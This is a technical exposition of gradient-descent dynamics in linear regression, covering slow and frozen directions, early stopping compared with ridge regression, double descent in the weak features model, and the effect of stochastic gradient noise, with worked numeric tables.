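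A model with 1,000 features finishes training more than a hundred times faster than one with 360, because 600 of its 1,000 directions are frozen and the other 400 all have rates well above zero.

The entries need not be Gaussian. Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2020), in *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models*, studied the number of steps until the squared length of the gradient falls below a chosen threshold. They proved that as the table grows, this number becomes the same for almost every random draw and for all distributions of the entries with mean zero, equal variance and a bounded fourth moment. For large problems of this kind, one can therefore predict the training time from α, the noise level and the threshold before collecting any data.

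Advani and Saxe show that when features outnumber examples, the time needed to fit noisy targets grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance. In the model with 1,000 features, ten times as much noise adds at most 3.4 units of time. They suggest that this may explain why neural networks need only slightly longer training to memorise randomly mislabelled examples.

The time constant in the table describes a single direction. Averaged over all directions, the squared gap falls somewhat faster than e^(−2s₋t), because few rates lie at the lower edge. Paquette et al. and Levi et al. both find an additional factor of t^(−3/2) late in training. This factor dominates the exponential for a long time when α is close to 1, but has little effect by comparison when α is far from 1.

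### As many features as examples

At α = 1, the lower edge reaches zero, so there is no gap between zero and the smallest rates. The density becomes √(4 − s)/(2π√s), which is approximately 1/(π√s) for small s. Some directions then have arbitrarily long time constants, and no single direction sets a final rate.

We can still work out how fast the model converges on average. The average of e^(−2st) over all directions is the fraction of the initial squared error in the weights that remains at time t, again without noise. Late in training, e^(−2st) is negligible except where s is very small, so we can use the simple form of the density and extend the integral to infinity:

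∫ e^(−2st) / (π√s) ds = (2/π) ∫ e^(−2tx²) dx = 1/√(2πt)

Both integrals start at 0. The middle step substitutes s = x², and the last uses the area under a Gaussian curve.

This is a power law in which each tenfold reduction of the error multiplies the total training time by a hundred. Under exponential convergence, each tenfold reduction would take the same additional time. The remaining error is 10% at t = 16, 1% at t = 1,600 and 0.1% at t = 160,000. At α = 0.5, less than one part in ten billion of the error remains by t = 100.

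The exponent depends on the density of rates near zero. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) gives another example, a linear system driven by a symmetric random matrix, shifted so that its smallest rate just reaches zero. In this system, the density near zero is proportional to √s instead of 1/√s, so very slow directions are much rarer. The response to a disturbance decays as t^(−3/2), a much faster power law.

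A real table has finitely many directions, so its convergence must eventually become exponential. For an n × n Gaussian table, however, the smallest rate is only on the order of 1/n². With 400 examples and 400 features, the slowest time constant is typically in the hundreds of thousands, and doubling both numbers roughly quadruples it. Paquette and colleagues therefore warn that the exponential rate of a finite problem can be meaningless when the problem is large. Almost every direction has already converged by the time convergence becomes exponential.

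### Waiting for the loss curve to flatten

People often watch the training loss and stop when it no longer seems to fall. In a linear model, a direction with rate s and remaining gap g contributes sg²/2 to the loss and s²g² to the speed at which the loss falls, so a frozen direction, whose rate is zero, contributes nothing to either. If two directions have equal gaps and one is a hundred times slower, the slower one contributes a hundredth as much to the loss and a ten-thousandth as much to the speed at which it falls.

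In the version of the rain example where rain and umbrellas agree on 99 days out of 100, the average squared error on the training days falls from 1 to 0.008 by t = 5, and by only another 0.0003 over the next unit of time. The weight for umbrellas should be 0, but at t = 5 it is 0.45, close to its peak, even though training looks finished on an ordinary plot of the error. Doubling the training time lowers the weight only to 0.41.

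The discrepancy is largest near the interpolation threshold. The next table gives late-training values for a large model at α = 1, trained from zero weights on noise-free targets, with true weights of length 1. The inputs have variance 1, so the squared error in the weights equals the average squared error on new data.

| Training time t | Squared error on new data | Squared error on training data |
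|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.000003 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0000001 |

The training error falls like t^(−3/2), so the error on new data is 4t times as large. Stopping at t = 100 because the training error had reached 0.0001 would leave an error of 0.04 on new data, which further training would reduce. With noisy targets, the training error falls only like 1/√t, because noise affects slow directions as much as fast ones. Fitting that noise also makes the test risk peak at p = n.

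If the training error can reach zero, plotting it on a logarithmic scale eventually shows exponential convergence as a nearly straight line, whose slope gives the slowest rate. A power law appears as a straight line if time is also on a logarithmic scale. For a linear model, one can also calculate the time constants directly from the singular values of X, which show any frozen directions that both plots miss.

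Levi and colleagues connect this lag to grokking, the sudden improvement on new data that some neural networks show long after they have fitted their training data. They count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold. When α is below 1, the error on new data is eventually 1/s₋ times the training error, so it crosses the threshold later. In the units used here, their formula for the delay is

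ln(1/(1 − √α)) / (1 − √α)²

which gives 14 at α = 0.5 and about 1,130 at α = 0.9. Accuracy on new data then rises steeply, although both errors have been falling smoothly all along. They conclude that in this model grokking is an artefact of how one measures accuracy and involves no change from memorising to understanding.

When some directions are frozen, predictions on new data can take even longer to improve. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) studies a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights (weight decay). The weights in the frozen directions then shrink too, at a rate equal to the weight decay. The paper's standard experiment uses 100 examples, 1,000 features, random starting weights of variance 1, a step size of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Combined with the Marchenko–Pastur value for the slowest rate, the paper's bounds imply that the training error falls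 below 0.01 by about step 1,500, while the error on new data stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Halving the weight decay roughly doubles this minimum.

The long second phase mostly removes the random starting weights, so the model gains less from it than its length might suggest. The features in this experiment have variance 1/1,000 and the true weights have length 1, so a model with all weights at zero would already have an error of 0.001 on new data. Xu and colleagues point out that training with small weight decay approaches the same solution that it would reach from zero weights with no weight decay.

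## What does stopping early do to the slow directions?

If training starts from zero weights and ends at time t, the weight along direction i is (1 − e^(−sᵢt))cᵢ, where cᵢ is the least-squares value. Ending training at a finite time, known as early stopping, therefore multiplies each least-squares value by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is closer to 1 for fast directions than for slow ones, so early stopping shrinks the slow directions most. Statisticians call such a set of factors a spectral filter.

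### Comparison with ridge regression

Ridge regression holds the weights back by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimises

‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ‖w‖²

where λ without a subscript is the strength of the penalty and not a singular value. Along direction i, this amounts to minimising sᵢ(a − cᵢ)² + λa² over the component a. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = cᵢsᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), so ridge regression keeps the fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of each least-squares value.

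Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting λ = 1/t. Both fractions then depend only on the product sᵢt.

| sᵢt | Early stopping keeps | Ridge regression keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83.3% |

Early stopping and ridge regression shrink the slow directions by almost the same amount, but ridge regression also shrinks the fast ones noticeably. It keeps 99.3% of the component along direction i only when sᵢt reaches 147.

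A different λ would not remove the discrepancy. To make ridge regression keep the same fraction as early stopping along direction i, the penalty would have to be

qᵢ = sᵢ/(e^(sᵢt) − 1)

which is different for every rate. Ali and colleagues turn this into an exact result: at time t, gradient flow from zero solves a least-squares problem with penalty qᵢ on the squared component along direction i. The penalty is heaviest on the slowest directions, where it is close to 1/t, and exponentially small on the fast ones. As training continues, it declines in every direction.

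When rain and umbrellas agree on nine days out of ten, the rate is 1.8 along the fast direction and 0.2 along the slow one. Stopping at t = 2.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.02 along the fast direction and 0.31 along the slow one. The matching ridge penalty is 0.4 along both.

Conversely, Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) prove in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* that a single step of gradient descent from zero gives the ridge solution if each direction has its own learning rate, 1/(sᵢ + λ). Ordinary gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions, so this result is useful for comparing the methods but isn't a practical training procedure.

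### The best stopping time for one direction

Suppose that the targets are y = Xw* plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², uncorrelated between examples. Let bᵢ be the component of the true weights along direction i. The least-squares value cᵢ then equals bᵢ plus a random error with variance σ²/(nsᵢ). At time t, the learned component differs from bᵢ for two reasons: training has not yet covered a fraction e^(−sᵢt) of the signal, and it has already absorbed a fraction 1 − e^(−sᵢt) of the random error. Squaring the difference and averaging over the noise gives

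bᵢ²e^(−2sᵢt) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−sᵢt))²/sᵢ

The left-hand term, the squared bias, falls during training, and the noise term rises. Ali and colleagues add up these expressions to get the estimation risk, which is the expected squared distance between the learned and the true weights. A frozen direction always contributes bᵢ² and adds no noise.

After full training, the noise term is σ²/(nsᵢ), so a direction that is nine times slower ends up with nine times as much error from noise. Early in training, the noise term is roughly σ²sᵢt²/n, so slower directions have less error from noise. At any time t, the noise term is at most about 0.41σ²t/n along every direction. Early stopping therefore limits the error from noise even when some rates are close to zero.

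To find the best time for one direction, write r for e^(−sᵢt). The expression becomes bᵢ²r² + σ²(1 − r)²/(nsᵢ), which is smallest when r = σ²/(σ² + nsᵢbᵢ²). Solving for the time gives

tᵢ = ln(1 + nsᵢbᵢ²/σ²)/sᵢ

If rain alone determines how wet the street is, the true weights are (1, 0), and bᵢ² is 0.5 along both directions. If the wetness measurements also have a noise variance of 0.1, then σ²/n is 0.01 for ten days, and the best stopping time is 2.5 for the fast direction and 12 for the slow one.

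The ratio R = nsᵢbᵢ²/σ² measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise along direction i, and the best fraction to learn is R/(1 + R). In the example, R is 90 along the fast direction and 10 along the slow one, so the model should learn 99% of the signal along the fast direction and 91% along the slow one. Reaching 91% along the slow direction takes nearly five times as long as reaching 99% along the fast one.

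### One stopping time for all directions

Training ends at the same time for every direction, so the stopping time has to be a compromise between them. The table below gives the estimation risk for three targets with the same inputs and noise.

| True weights for rain and umbrellas | Where the signal lies | Stop at t = 1.6 | Stop at t = 12 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Both directions | 0.274 | 0.051 | 0.056 |
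| (½, ½) | Fast direction only | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| (½, −½) | Slow direction only | 0.272 | 0.051 | 0.056 |

When the signal lies only along the fast direction, the best stopping time is about 1.6, and stopping then cuts the error by more than 80%. For the other two targets, the best stopping time is about 12, which improves on full training by only 8%. Stopping at 1.6 on these targets gives nearly five times the error of full training.

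The best stopping time for the weights (1, 0) is almost the same as the slow direction's. Training until then raises the fast direction's error only from 0.0055 to 0.0056. Stopping at the fast direction's best time would leave most of the slow direction's signal unlearned.

With noisy targets, some finite stopping time always gives a lower estimation risk than full training, because the error rises along every non-frozen direction once t passes the largest tᵢ. Sonthalia and colleagues prove a similar result for the error on new data, averaged over true weights that favour no direction. They also note an exception for actual gradient descent, where a learning rate that decays quickly enough keeps the total training time finite however many steps the model takes. Such a schedule already stops training early, so stopping even sooner may not help.

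The estimation risk weights errors along all directions equally. The error in predictions on the training inputs weights each direction's error in proportion to its rate sᵢ. This weighting doesn't change the best stopping time for each direction, but it makes the best single stopping time for all directions depend more on the fast ones.

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest estimating a single stopping time by putting the average of the non-zero rates into the formula for tᵢ. They tested this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 1,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. For the digits, the estimate was usually close to the best stopping time, and when it wasn't, the two times still gave similar errors. Results for the photographs were qualitatively similar. However, the tests combined real inputs with targets generated from random true weights, which spread the signal evenly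 over all directions on average.

Even with an evenly spread signal, the estimate can fail if the rates differ widely. In the rain example with true weights (1, 0), the average rate is 1 and the estimated time is 3.9, which gives an error of 0.124 instead of 0.051. According to the paper, the estimate should work when most rates are close to a typical value.

A compromise is also easy when the signal is weak. For small R, ln(1 + R) is approximately R, so tᵢ is approximately nbᵢ²/σ², which does not depend on the rate. This can happen in the weak features model, for example with 400 examples, 225 of 1,000 inputs, true weights of length 1 and no noise other than the contribution of the missing inputs. The effective noise variance is then about 0.775, and bᵢ² averages 0.001. At that average, the best time is 0.31 for the fastest direction and 0.51 for the slowest, although their rates differ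 by a factor of 49. Stopping at t = 0.4 keeps 71% of the fastest direction and 2.5% of the slowest, not far from the ideal 61% and 3.1%. Finding the effect on test error requires averaging over random data.

### How close early stopping comes to the best ridge penalty

If bᵢ² has the same value b² in every direction, the best fraction to learn is

nsᵢb²/(σ² + nsᵢb²) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), with λ = σ²/(nb²)

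This is exactly the filter of ridge regression, so one penalty is right for all directions. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, prove that early stopping does not match ridge regression with the best penalty, except in trivial cases. The difference can be tiny. In the rain example with true weights (1, 0), the best penalty, 0.02, gives an error of 0.05095, and early stopping gives 0.05101.

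Ali and colleagues show that when λ = 1/t, the estimation risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every time t. This holds for any data matrix and any true weights, if training starts from zero and the targets follow the linear model with uncorrelated noise of equal variance.

The proof compares the risks of gradient flow and ridge regression one direction at a time, with x standing for sᵢt. The bias of gradient flow is never larger, because e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). Its noise term can be larger, because 1 − e^(−x) can exceed x/(1 + x). The ratio of these two factors is at most 1.2985, reached near x = 1.8, and squaring it shows that the noise term is at most 1.69 times as large. The squared bias of ridge regression has no such limit relative to that of gradient flow, and at x = 5 it is about 600 times as large.

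For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove the bound of 1.69 only for the Bayes risk, which averages the risk over noise and over random true weights that favour no direction. Under the same assumption, the risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression when both methods use their best settings. For the estimation risk, *Accelerated Gradient Flow* (Sheng and Ali, 2022) lowers the upper limit to 1.08 by allowing stopping times other than 1/λ. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio at the best settings was 1.0036.

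The assumption that the signal is evenly spread favours ridge regression, because a single penalty is then ideal. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. They show that, however the signal is distributed over the directions, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has a prediction error at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The constant may exceed 1.69. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the inputs are independent after a suitable rotation and rescaling, that they have no heavy tails, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is limited.

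In some problems, gradient descent is far better than ridge regression. Suppose that the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction falls like 1/i² and the squared true weight falls slightly faster than 1/i⁷, so that the signal lies mainly along the fastest directions. In the worst case, the error of ridge regression falls no faster than n^(−0.80), where n is the number of training examples, while that of gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−0.89). At these rates, ignoring constant factors, a thousand times as much data divides the error of ridge regression by about 250 and that of gradient descent by about 460. Ridge regression does worse because a penalty strong enough to suppress noise along the slow directions also removes too much signal along the fast ones.

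For other loss functions, early stopping resembles a ridge penalty less closely. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves a bound for any smooth convex loss. When the stopping time is suitably matched to the penalty strength, the weight vectors from gradient descent and ridge have a length ratio between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

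### Noise or signal along the slow directions

We can also turn the formula for tᵢ around and ask which true weights would make a given stopping time ideal for every direction. The answer is

bᵢ² = (σ²/n)(e^(sᵢt) − 1)/sᵢ

which grows roughly exponentially with the rate. In the rain example, stopping at t = 2.5 would be ideal if bᵢ² were 0.49 along the fast direction and 0.03 along the slow one. Early stopping thus suits targets that depend mostly on the fast directions, while ridge regression suits targets that depend equally on all of them. The singular values of X cannot settle which case applies, because they do not depend on the targets. In practice, people usually set some data aside and stop when the error on them starts to rise.

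Learning a slow direction can be harmful even if it carries signal, when the noise along it is strong enough. Coeurdoux and colleagues show this in a model with many outputs, where half of the directions have rate 1 and half have rate 0.01. The true weight matrix contains a single pattern, which appears in the learned weights as an eigenvalue separate from those produced by noise. The pattern becomes visible early, through the fast directions. Later, the slow directions add noise with ten times the standard deviation, and the separate eigenvalue disappears again if the signal is of intermediate strength. A strong enough signal stays visible, and a very weak one never appears. When all directions have the same rate, the pattern stays visible once it appears.

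Early stopping also becomes unnecessary if something else already suppresses the slow directions enough. Sonthalia and colleagues find that for an evenly spread signal, a ridge penalty at or above its best value makes the average error fall throughout training. Stark and Steinberger find the same, but add that this can fail if the true weights lie along the fastest direction.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, find a similar threshold without an explicit penalty. They study a kernel method, which is equivalent to a linear model on a large, fixed set of features computed from the inputs. The correct labels follow a linear rule, but a fraction ε of the training labels is random. The nonlinear features enable the model to memorise these random labels. On new inputs, they also have the same effect as a ridge penalty, whose strength is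 the weight of the nonlinear part relative to the linear part. If this strength is below

π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

the classification error on new inputs eventually rises, so early stopping helps. At or above the threshold, the error falls until the model has fitted every random label. The threshold is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 when half of them are. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained to the end, has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

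They also trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error only after memorising all the cars, and gained almost nothing from early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether such networks learn features that act like the built-in penalty of their kernel.

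## How does test error depend on the number of weak features and the length of training?

The formulas for a single direction hold for a fixed data matrix X. The test risk of the weak features model is an average over the training inputs, the noise, the new example and the random choice of p inputs out of d. Belkin and colleagues calculated this average for infinite training time, and Veiga and colleagues calculated it for every finite time.

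The inputs in a new example are independent with variance 1, so an error in any weight adds its square to the expected squared prediction error. The test risk is therefore the expected squared distance between the learned and true weights of the chosen inputs, plus the effective noise variance τ², which is σ² plus the sum of the squared true weights of the missing inputs. Let ‖b‖² be the sum of the squared true weights of the chosen inputs.

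### Infinite training time

The theorem of Belkin and colleagues gives the following test risk for a model trained from zero weights to the pseudoinverse solution.

| Features used | Test risk |
|---|---|
| p ≤ n − 2 | τ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) |
| n − 1 ≤ p ≤ n + 1 | infinite |
| p ≥ n + 2 | ‖b‖²(1 − n/p) + τ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) |

Breiman and Freedman had already found the values for p ≤ n. The formulas are exact for any number of examples, whereas most similar results hold only in the limit of large tables.

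Below the threshold, no directions are frozen, so infinite training removes all of the initial error and leaves only the error from noise. The average square of this error along direction i is τ²/(nsᵢ). The sum of 1/(nsᵢ) over all directions equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹, one for each feature. The reciprocal of each entry is the squared length of the part of that feature's column orthogonal to the other p − 1 columns. If this part is short, the data hardly determine the feature's weight, and a little noise can cause a large error in it.

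With Gaussian inputs, the squared length of this part is a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard Gaussian numbers. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or 2. Each of the p features therefore contributes 1/(n − p − 1), which gives the first line of the table.

Above the threshold, the error has two perpendicular parts, so their squares add. One part lies along the frozen directions, where the weights stay at zero and the model misses the signal. The n rows of X span a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space. This subspace contains a fraction n/p of ‖b‖² on average, so the model misses the remaining 1 − n/p. The other part again comes from noise, but with the roles of rows and columns swapped. It depends on the size of the component of each example's row that lies outside the span of the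 other n − 1 rows. This component lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions, so each of the n examples contributes 1/(p − n − 1).

Near the threshold, any single table gives a finite error, but the average error becomes infinite because a few rare tables give very large errors. When p = n, the error involves the reciprocal of a single squared Gaussian number. This number falls below 0.0001 about 0.8% of the time, and those cases alone add at least 80 to the mean reciprocal. It falls below 0.000001 about 0.08% of the time, which adds at least 800, and this lower bound keeps growing without limit as the cutoff shrinks.

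The average describes individual tables better away from the threshold. Belkin and colleagues prove that, as the table grows at a fixed ratio p/n, the probability that a single run's error is close to its expected value approaches 1. The guarantee weakens as p/n approaches 1. It is also informative only for large datasets, and with the 40 examples in their plots it does not exclude any value of the error.

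### The rise and fall with 40 examples

Those plots use d = 100 inputs, a true weight vector of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. When the model uses p randomly chosen inputs, ‖b‖² averages p/100 and τ² averages 1.04 − p/100. The theorem then gives these values.

| Features used (p) | Average τ² | Factor multiplying τ² | Signal lost in frozen directions | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |
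| 20 | 0.84 | 2.05 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0.66 | 39 | 0 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.62 | 41 | 0.02 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With 20 features, the model has a higher test error than one that always predicts zero. The chosen inputs explain a fifth of the signal, but estimating their weights from 40 examples doubles the error from everything they leave unexplained. Below the threshold, adding features always increases test error here, so the curve lacks the initial fall usually seen in double descent. Among models with at most 40 features, the one with no features has the lowest test error.

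Beyond the threshold, additional inputs explain more of the target, so less of it acts as noise. The smallest non-zero rates also increase, so the model can fit the remaining noise with smaller weights. The signal lost in frozen directions grows, but more slowly than the noise contribution falls. At p = 100, the lost signal makes up nine tenths of the test risk.

A model with 100 features can represent every function that a model with 20 of them can, and many more, yet it predicts better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains such results by arguing that a flexible model need not overfit if it has a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here the preference is for the shortest weight vector, which gradient flow starting from zero finds without an explicit penalty.

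Using every input isn't always best. It beats using none only if

‖w*‖²/σ² > d/(d − n − 1)

In the plotted case, the left side is 25 and the right side is about 1.7. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.04, the test risk would be 2.28 with all the inputs and 2 with none.

### Choosing the most useful features first

The "prescient" rule gives a different curve. To plot it, Belkin and colleagues make the squared true weight of the j-th input proportional to 1/j² and add the inputs from largest weight to smallest. The first input alone carries 61% of the signal, and the first ten carry 95%.

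With everything else unchanged, the theorem gives the lowest risk, 0.12, at p = 14. The risk still becomes infinite around p = 40. Beyond that threshold, it falls to about 0.44 at p = 53, then rises to 0.67 at p = 100 because the later inputs explain almost nothing while the number of frozen directions keeps growing. Someone who knows the right order can therefore use 14 inputs and get less than a fifth of the error that everyone gets with 100.

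Knowing the order thus removes the advantage of the largest model, but not the peak.

### Other kinds of features

The peak doesn't require Gaussian inputs either. The second model of Belkin and colleagues fits a function on a circle as a sum of waves, using a random set of points as examples and a random set of frequencies as features. The targets contain no noise. In a simulation with 1,024 possible frequencies and about 256 points, the error again rises sharply where the number of features matches the number of points, then declines as more features are added. If the model uses all the frequencies, its average error is 0.75, which equals the share of the signal that lies in frozen directions.

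*Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* considers large models that have access to every relevant feature, and it allows those features to be correlated. It proves that the risk below the threshold remains σ²/(1 − p/n), with the peak at p = n, provided that a measure of the dependence between features grows more slowly than their number. The measure applies after a rescaling that removes ordinary correlations, so correlation alone does not move the peak. If the condition fails, the peak can shift. Above the threshold, the paper bounds the risk by an expression that increases with the ratio of the largest to the smallest population variance along any direction. The Gaussian curve may therefore be too optimistic for features with very unequal variances, although an upper bound doesn't show that the risk itself must increase with that ratio.

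### Finite training time

For a single direction, the error at time t consists of signal the model has not yet learned and noise it has already fitted. Veiga and colleagues average this error over random tables. The missing inputs and the noise together form a mean-zero vector independent of X, so its cross term with the signal averages to zero.

The right singular vectors of a Gaussian table are random, so the squared length of the gap between the starting weights and the true ones is split equally, on average, among the p directions, whatever the singular values are. To calculate the signal's contribution, we can therefore average each direction's share and the factor e^(−2sᵢt) separately and multiply the results. Without this independence, we would need to know whether the slow directions contain more of the signal than the fast ones.

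Let Δ² be the squared distance between the starting and the true weights, counted over all d inputs. A random choice of p inputs includes an average of pΔ²/d, so each direction receives Δ²/d. The test risk at time t is then

R(t) = (Δ²/d)·[max(0, p − n) + Σ e^(−2sᵢt)] + τ²·[1 + (1/n) Σ (1 − e^(−sᵢt))²/sᵢ]

where τ² now stands for its average over the choice of inputs. Both sums run over the directions that are not frozen, and we average them over random tables. (In Veiga and colleagues, the risk is half of this, because they put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error.)

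The first bracket contains the error in the signal. Its first term, max(0, p − n), is the number of frozen directions, whose contribution never changes, and its sum is the signal still unlearned in the other directions, which shrinks to zero. The second bracket contains the effect of noise, including the unseen features. Its 1 is the noise in the new example, which training cannot remove, and its sum is the noise the weights have picked up from the training data. If the starting weights are zero, the formula reduces to the infinite-time theorem as t goes to infinity.

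The infinite peak at p = n becomes finite if training stops at any finite time t. As in the analysis of early stopping, the noise term along any direction is at most about 0.41τ²t/n, because (1 − e^(−x))²/x, where x = sᵢt, never exceeds 0.407, its value at x ≈ 1.26. At most n directions are not frozen, so noise from the training data adds at most 0.41τ²t to the test risk by time t.

At the threshold, the noise sum grows more slowly than this bound. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sum divided by n is approximately 0.66√t − 0.5 at late times. At t = 100 this is 6.1, compared with a bound of 41. The noise contribution grows without limit, but a tenfold increase takes about a hundred times as much training.

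The next table applies the formula to large models with the same settings as before: 2.5 inputs per example, true weights of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The columns refer to 400 examples and 1,000 inputs, the sizes that Veiga and colleagues use. Training starts from zero.

| Training time t | 200 features | 400 features | 600 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
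| 1 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 4.57 | 1.52 | 0.67 |
| Infinite | 1.68 | infinite | 1.52 | 0.67 |

At t = 1, the table shows no peak in the risk, which falls steadily as the model gets larger. By t = 10, a low peak has appeared at the threshold, and it keeps growing long after the risk of the other models has settled. Double descent in the number of features therefore develops during training. Veiga and colleagues plot the same development and find that early stopping helps for most ratios of features to examples.

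The benefit of stopping early depends on the size of the model. With 200 features, the risk reaches its minimum of about 0.98 at roughly t = 0.4, and full training raises it to 1.68. At the threshold, training too long can raise the risk without limit. Stopping early barely helps the model with all 1,000 features, because the only noise in its training data is σ² and none of its non-zero rates is below 0.34. Ridge regression can also remove the peak. As Belkin and colleagues note, Hastie and colleagues showed that the risk curve loses its double descent shape when the penalty strength is chosen optimally.

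### The effect of the starting weights

Starting from zero is important for the second descent. With the random starting weights that Veiga and colleagues use, Δ² is close to 2 instead of 1 in a large model, which doubles the error in the frozen directions.

With the noise variance of 0.04, the risk after infinite training still peaks and then declines beyond the threshold, but only to about 1.25, near p = 900. It then rises slightly, to 1.27 with all 1,000 features, so the largest model is no longer the best. A model with no features has a risk of 1.04, so from this starting point no fully trained model beyond the threshold is worth using.

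The formula in the paper's appendix is the right one for reproducing such numbers, because the main-text version for large tables gives the unlearned signal only half the coefficient that the exact formula implies. The published conference paper by Veiga and colleagues has the same coefficient. The value at t = 0 confirms that this is a mistake. With 200 of 1,000 inputs, Δ² = 2 and no noise in the targets, the squared error before training must be 1.2, with 0.4 from the chosen inputs and 0.8 from the missing ones. The main-text formula, doubled to give the full squared error, yields 1.0.

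In simulations with 1,000 inputs and a step size of 0.001, ordinary gradient descent closely matched the predicted curves. The deviations were slightly larger near the threshold, where Veiga and colleagues suspect that the rates of a finite table approach the Marchenko–Pastur law more slowly.

### Noise from single examples and small batches

The gradient of the loss on a randomly chosen example or batch equals, on average, the gradient on the whole table. Each step of stochastic gradient descent is therefore a full gradient step plus a random deviation with mean zero.

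Veiga and colleagues approximate this process by a stochastic gradient flow:

dw = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n · dt + (√γ/n)‖y − Xw‖Xᵀ dB

The first term is gradient flow. In the second, dB is a vector of n independent random increments of Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The random term grows with the learning rate γ and with the length of the vector of training errors. If the model fits every example perfectly, the gradient of the loss on each one is zero, so it makes no difference which example the algorithm picks.

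We can again look at one direction at a time. Let E be the average squared error on the training data. The component aᵢ then obeys

daᵢ = sᵢ(cᵢ − aᵢ)dt + √(γsᵢE) dBᵢ

The random term vanishes along frozen directions, so the noise cannot move the weights there either. Along the other directions, it spreads the weights around the path of gradient flow. If Vᵢ is the variance of this spread, the random term increases it at the rate γsᵢE, while the pull towards cᵢ reduces it at the rate 2sᵢVᵢ. Once the two balance,

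Vᵢ = γE/2

The rate sᵢ cancels because a slow direction receives less noise than a fast one, but the noise also decays more slowly there. Both directions end up with the same spread.

The size of the model now matters through the training error E. Above the interpolation threshold, gradient flow drives E to zero, so the noise dies out and the weights settle on the same solution as without it. Probabilists call this behaviour pinning. Below the threshold, p weights can absorb only a fraction p/n of the noise in n examples, and the average training error levels off at τ²(1 − p/n). Adding up the spread over all p directions gives the late-time increase in test risk:

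(γp/2)·τ²·(1 − p/n) for p < n, and 0 for p ≥ n

Veiga and colleagues write this in terms of α = p/n, ψ = d/n and a rescaled learning rate γ′ = γd. For true weights of length 1, their expression for half the squared error is

(γ′/4)·(α/ψ)·(1 − α/ψ + σ²)·max(1 − α, 0)

The rescaling keeps the increase finite as the model grows. If γ shrinks faster than 1/d, the effect of the noise disappears in a large model.

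For 400 examples, 1,000 inputs, a learning rate of 0.001 and no noise in the targets, the late-time increase in risk is largest at p = 176, where it is 0.041. The risk under gradient flow there is 1.47, so training on one example at a time raises it by only about 3%. At the threshold, where gradient flow has its infinite peak, the calculation gives no increase. Mini-batch noise therefore does not cause or remove double descent in this model. With batches of several examples, the increase is smaller because the deviations partly cancel.

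Valeyre's result for fresh examples has the same form without the factor 1 − p/n. The factor appears here because the algorithm reuses the same n examples, which the model has already partly fitted.

### Which steps are heuristic

The formula for R(t) under gradient flow is exact for tables of any size. The correction for stochastic gradient descent rests on several approximations.

The equation replaces discrete jumps with continuous Gaussian noise. Veiga and colleagues cite a theorem that the resulting averages differ from those of the real algorithm by at most a constant times γ. The correction is also proportional to γ, so the theorem is too weak to confirm it. They also treat every training example as if it had the average squared error, although some examples have much larger errors than others and produce more noise.

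To solve the equation, they use a path integral, a method from physics that sums over all the paths the weights could take. For small γ, paths close to the gradient flow path dominate, and the spread around it is approximately Gaussian. This step has no general proof when the noise strength depends on the current weights, as it does here. They also replace the average of a product of two sums over the rates with the product of their averages, which is reasonable for large tables because such sums hardly vary from one table to another.

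The late-time formula agreed well with simulations of actual stochastic gradient descent, which used 400 examples, 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, averaged over 1,000 random subsets of inputs. In the simulations, as in the formula, the correction disappeared above the threshold.

Early in training, the difference is instead greatest for models above the threshold. The total spread initially grows at γE times the sum of the rates sᵢ, and this sum averages p, so more features mean more noise while the training error is large. Later, the training error of the large models vanishes and their weights settle, so the difference becomes greatest below the threshold.

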